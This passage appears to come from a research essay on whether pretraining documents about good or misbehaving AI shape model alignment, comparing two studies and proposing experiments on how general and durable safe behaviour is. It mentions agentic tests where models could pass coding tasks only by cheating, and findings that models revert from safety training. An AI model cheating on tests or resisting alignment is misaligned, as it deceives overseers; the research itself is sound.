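On questions like those used by Tice and colleagues, the three versions differed in the expected order, though by less than in the earlier study. On most tests of ordinary chat, the version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with no added documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly.

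The two studies are hard to compare directly. OpenAI used about a sixteenth as many tokens of alignment documents, added them later, and followed them with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Its results may also reflect the effect's breadth more than its persistence, because the effect remained visible on questions close to the documents but not on questions further from them.

Both teams found that documents about misbehaving AI did not reliably make the final model worse. After post-training, the model that Tice and colleagues trained on extra documents of this kind made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Both teams suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

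Other experiments have found that brief further training can weaken safety behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To distinguish general values from coverage, researchers could train models on honest answers in a few subjects and test their honesty in others, varying the number of examples and the number of subjects separately. If more examples about medicine and law kept improving honesty about finance, the models would be learning something general. If honesty about finance improved only when the training set included finance, the gains would come from coverage, as in the lookup table.

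The shortest-program method could measure how much a base model has to learn to behave safely. The experiment should start from a model pretrained on as little assistant-like text as possible, such as Bilibili's Pure, and its tests should include rare requests. If a program of a few kilobytes matched a fully post-trained assistant on every test, the thin-layer argument would hold for safety, at least regarding the amount learned. Safety would involve many separate lessons if the program had to keep growing as the requests became rarer.

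To test whether safe behaviour persists, researchers could compare assistants that initially look equally safe. They could train copies of one base model on 10,000, 100,000 and a million demonstrations, using safety tests on which all three score about the same. They would then give each copy the same further training on unrelated tasks, with several random seeds and answers of similar length, and repeat the safety tests. If the copy trained on a million demonstrations kept more of its safe behaviour, the extra data would have made its alignment more durable, even though it hadn't raised the initial safety scores. If all three declined at the same rate, the extra data would have improved the model's skills or coverage without making its safety last longer.
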